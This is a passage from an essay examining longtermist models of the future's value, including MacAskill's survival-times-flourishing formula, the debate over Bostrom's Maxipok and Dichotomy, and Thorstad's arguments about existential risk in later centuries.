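| F | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| S × F | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Gain from raising F to 100% ÷ gain from removing all existential risk | 34 | 44 |

Both columns describe the same world, with almost the same expected value, but existential risk is 10.5% in the left-hand column and 8.5% in the right-hand one. Improving the trajectory also looks more important relative to preventing catastrophe in the right-hand column. The benefit of preventing every dictatorship would count entirely as a reduction in existential risk in the left-hand column and entirely as an improvement in trajectory in the right-hand one.

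S and F therefore have to use the same line. An analyst who took S from the left-hand column and F from the right-hand one would count the dictatorships twice and get 0.895 × 0.196 ≈ 0.175. The opposite mistake leaves the dictatorships out and gives 0.915 × 0.200 = 0.183. These errors are easy to make when the two estimates come from different people. AI Impacts' survey question, for example, counts permanent and severe disempowerment along with extinction, so a value of S based on it doesn't match an F that includes some takeovers.

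The line can also make a small improvement look large. MacAskill recommends research on what goals to give AI systems, partly so that a superintelligence would still produce a good future if it escaped human control. Suppose S is 80%, F is 10%, and half of the catastrophes are takeovers that leave a future worth nothing. If this research makes each of those futures worth 1%, they no longer count as catastrophes. Existential risk falls from 20% to 10%, F falls to 9%, and the expected value rises from 8% to 8.1%. It would be true that the research had halved existential risk, even though it had improved humanity's prospects by only about 1%.

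The zero point for value is also a choice. MacAskill measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and he thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if we didn't. An AI that filled space with worthless structures might therefore displace aliens who would have used that space well. Its effect would then be very bad rather than close to zero, so by his definition humanity would have survived. He doesn't want to strengthen the case for F by reclassifying AI takeover this way, so when aliens matter, he suggests measuring value from a baseline in which such an AI has taken over.

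### Whether the worlds that need saving are worse

A badly run world is more likely to suffer an existential catastrophe, and it may also waste its future if it avoids one. In an example from MacAskill, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%.

Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody hadn't prevented it. This is strong evidence that the world is badly run, since

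0.5 × 0.38 ÷ 0.2 = 95%.

The expected value of F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so the rescue is worth only about a fifth as much as it would be at the average of 10%.

The example also contains a trap for anyone using the formula. F should be an average over the worlds that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often. Weighted correctly, it is

(0.49 × 19% + 0.31 × 1%) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 12%.

The expected value of the future is therefore about 9.6% of the value of the best feasible future. Multiplying the two simple averages gives 8%, which is too low. The fall to 1.9% is a little steeper than MacAskill's figures imply.

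MacAskill's argument lowers the value of last-minute rescues much more than the value of reform. Turning a badly run world into a well-run one reduces its risk of catastrophe by 36 percentage points and also raises F from 1% to 19%. With his numbers, such a reform does about 26 times as much good as rescues that prevent the same number of catastrophes but change nothing else. MacAskill suggests that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also be the ones where threats and suffering on a vast scale are most likely, so on some moral views a rescue could do harm.

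But worlds rescued from takeover could also be better than average. Nobody knows how much capability AI developers could in principle get from a given amount of computing power. If they could get a great deal, AI systems would become dangerous more quickly, making a takeover more likely, but the same computing power could also create more value. Learning that someone had prevented a takeover would therefore be a reason to expect a more valuable future. MacAskill finds this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds, though he calls the question debatable.

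Whether a narrow escape is evidence about how well people would use the future probably depends on the danger. If terrorists nearly kill everyone with a pathogen that governments had ignored, that is evidence of bad government. A near miss by an asteroid that nobody could have seen coming is almost no evidence either way.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom advises people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok. In MacAskill's terms, it amounts to raising S and ignoring F.

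In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule. They first restate it more precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible improvement in the future would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest improvement possible through lowering existential risk.

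That would be true if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or very good, and if nothing we did could change this. F would then be almost fixed, so only S would be worth working on. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and examine several reasons for believing it.

One argument is that any sufficiently good civilisation might eventually become nearly ideal. People might keep learning about morality, and as they grew richer they might run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments so that he would never change his mind. Rich people may also never run out of things to want for themselves, for example if many of them each want to be the richest. And people who do spend their wealth on moral causes may choose the wrong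 ones, such as filling space with temples to their god.

Dichotomy might also be true if value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy, free people were living at peace on a restored Earth and beyond, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that such a society would already be close to the limit. But for Dichotomy to hold, the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, and high enough that we aren't already close to it.

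There also seems to be no matching limit on how bad the future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a good society in one solar system were close to the limit on how good the future can be, even a minuscule chance of a hell spread across 10²² star systems would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who believed that would have no reason to follow Bostrom's rule.

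Another possibility is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. A civilisation that found it would have an excellent future, and any other future would be close to worthless in comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether this is true. Reports of intense experiences give it some support. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may work the same way.

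They think two further considerations count against Dichotomy, whichever of these arguments is right. First, different groups may divide up the universe. If the groups that use their resources in the best way hold 30% of it, the future might be worth about 30% of the maximum, and increasing their share slightly would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. Second, we should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true. If we average a probability distribution that has two separate peaks with distributions that don't, the result generally gives more probability to outcomes between the peaks.

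MacAskill and Assadi concede that the argument from uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because much more might be at stake if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. They answer that if we gave extra weight to theories with higher stakes, our decisions would soon depend entirely on the most extreme theory. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, also questioned the argument about division. The reader argued that if the universe were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and most futures with survivors would be about equally good. This objection holds if the groups develop independently, but if they all inherited their values from one civilisation on Earth, improving those values before the division would raise the average.

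Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the 2015 paper, disagreed with the whole approach. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that a rule of thumb can't be false, because nobody expects it to be right every time. It should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi replaced Bostrom's rule with a much stronger claim, which he might not have accepted even when he broadly believed in the rule, and then needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He also thinks it isn't enough to show that better actions exist, because people need practical guidance on finding them.

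Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best futures would leave a future less than 10% as good as one without the lock-in. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Bostrom's rule would already be trying to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

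Part of this disagreement is about how broadly to define existential catastrophe. Suppose a lock-in reduces the value of the future from 10% of the best feasible one to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt would call this an existential catastrophe, since only a twentieth of the value is left. Under the definition in *Supplement*, humanity has survived, so Bostrom's rule would give no reason to prevent the lock-in. The rule gives the wrong answer more often when catastrophe is defined more narrowly.

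A wider definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because some lock-ins would remove a tenth or a third of the future's value, and nobody knows how common they are. MacAskill and Assadi show that Bostrom's rule can fail and that the usual reasons for trusting it are weak, but they don't show that trying to improve lock-ins directly would work better overall. Another reader pointed out that the rule has a practical advantage, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should last forever.

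### Risk in later centuries

If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving this century may not be worth very much. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works this out with a simple model, in which each century of human life has the same value v and every century has the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

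At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f of its present level. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, which includes both this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v.

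Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century, because the next century's dangers would remain. Thorstad therefore thinks pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. A reduction of fixed absolute size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth only a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% per century as when it is 0.2%.

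Making the future better over time doesn't help much if the risk stays high. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1 centuries in the simple model and 0.5 if the value of each century grows linearly. It is worth 4.5 if value grows with the square of time, and about 60 if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century in the simple model.

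The conclusion changes if today's danger is temporary. Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is going through a "time of perils", in which its technology has outgrown its wisdom, and that it will be much safer if it survives this period. If the risk stays at 20% a century until the perils end, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has the value shown in the table, measured in centuries of human life.

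| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is very valuable only if the period of peril is short and the time after it is very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to do a great deal to survive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and may do better to enjoy the time left.

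Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end soon. Greater wisdom might help, but writers who appeal to it rarely explain how it would reduce risk by a large factor. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as some have done on the environment, but they may also underinvest because each country would rather let others pay. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over a century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against a superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth.

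Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every danger. This is a large omission, because if institutions run by AI could be as stable as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think, they might keep the risk close to zero for millions of years. But AI could also make every later century more dangerous, and Thorstad is right that an argument for safety has to show which is more likely.

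A related mistake is to assume that a small change in humanity's overall chance of survival is easy to achieve. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom assumes a population of a billion that could last another billion years. But the risk must stay below about two in a million in every century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require making the world vastly safer for millions of centuries.

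Thorstad also points out that preventing one danger is worth less if others remain. He recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. In one version of their model, the cost was about 13 cents to $5 per year of human life saved. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 to $200. If the spending reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250 to $1,000. These models treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so they don't include permanent dictatorships or AI takeovers that leave people alive.

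In MacAskill's formula, high risk in later centuries means a low L, which reduces the value of raising S and raising F in the same proportion. A point of F is therefore still worth eight times a point of S. *High risk, low reward* similarly suggests that pessimism about risk should reduce the value of other attempts to improve the long-term future. This is a stronger reason to help people alive today than to work on one outcome instead of the other. The one exception is that if preventing a catastrophe is evidence that every century is dangerous, L is probably lower in the worlds that people save, which counts specifically against work on S.

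A very low L also undermines the formula. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is about two in ten billion. Nearly all the expected value then lies in the next few centuries, but MacAskill's derivation treats the value of those centuries as negligible. His formula therefore works only if the time of perils ends, or if the risk is already much lower than 20%.

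### Lowering the risk at the cost of the trajectory

Later risk also affects decisions that improve one outcome and worsen the other. The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* was a bad choice because it reduced the future's value by 5% to remove a 1% risk of extinction. If the risk had been 5%, the gain would have equaled the loss.

Now suppose, using Thorstad's simple model, that the risk is 1% in every century and the government permanently halves it. The expected future grows from 99 centuries to 199. Even if each century is 5% less valuable, the total is worth as much as 189 centuries at today's value, so the government is well worth having. The gain would roughly cancel out if the government also halved the value of every century. An adviser therefore needs to know how long the protection would last as well as how much risk it would remove.

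But a government can protect people for ever only if it lasts for ever, and its faults might last too. If the loss of freedom turned out to be 60% instead of 5%, nobody could correct the mistake. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that important international laws should expire unless people vote to renew them. That would let people end a bad government, but also one that was keeping them alive.

Smaller policies involve similar trade-offs. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Suppose also that keeping the most powerful AI models in a few hands would raise S to 82% by making it harder for terrorists to misuse them. If the resulting concentration of power lowered F to 9.5%, the expected value of the future would fall from 8% to about 7.8%. The restriction would be worthwhile only if F stayed above about 9.76%, and no one can currently estimate F nearly that precisely.
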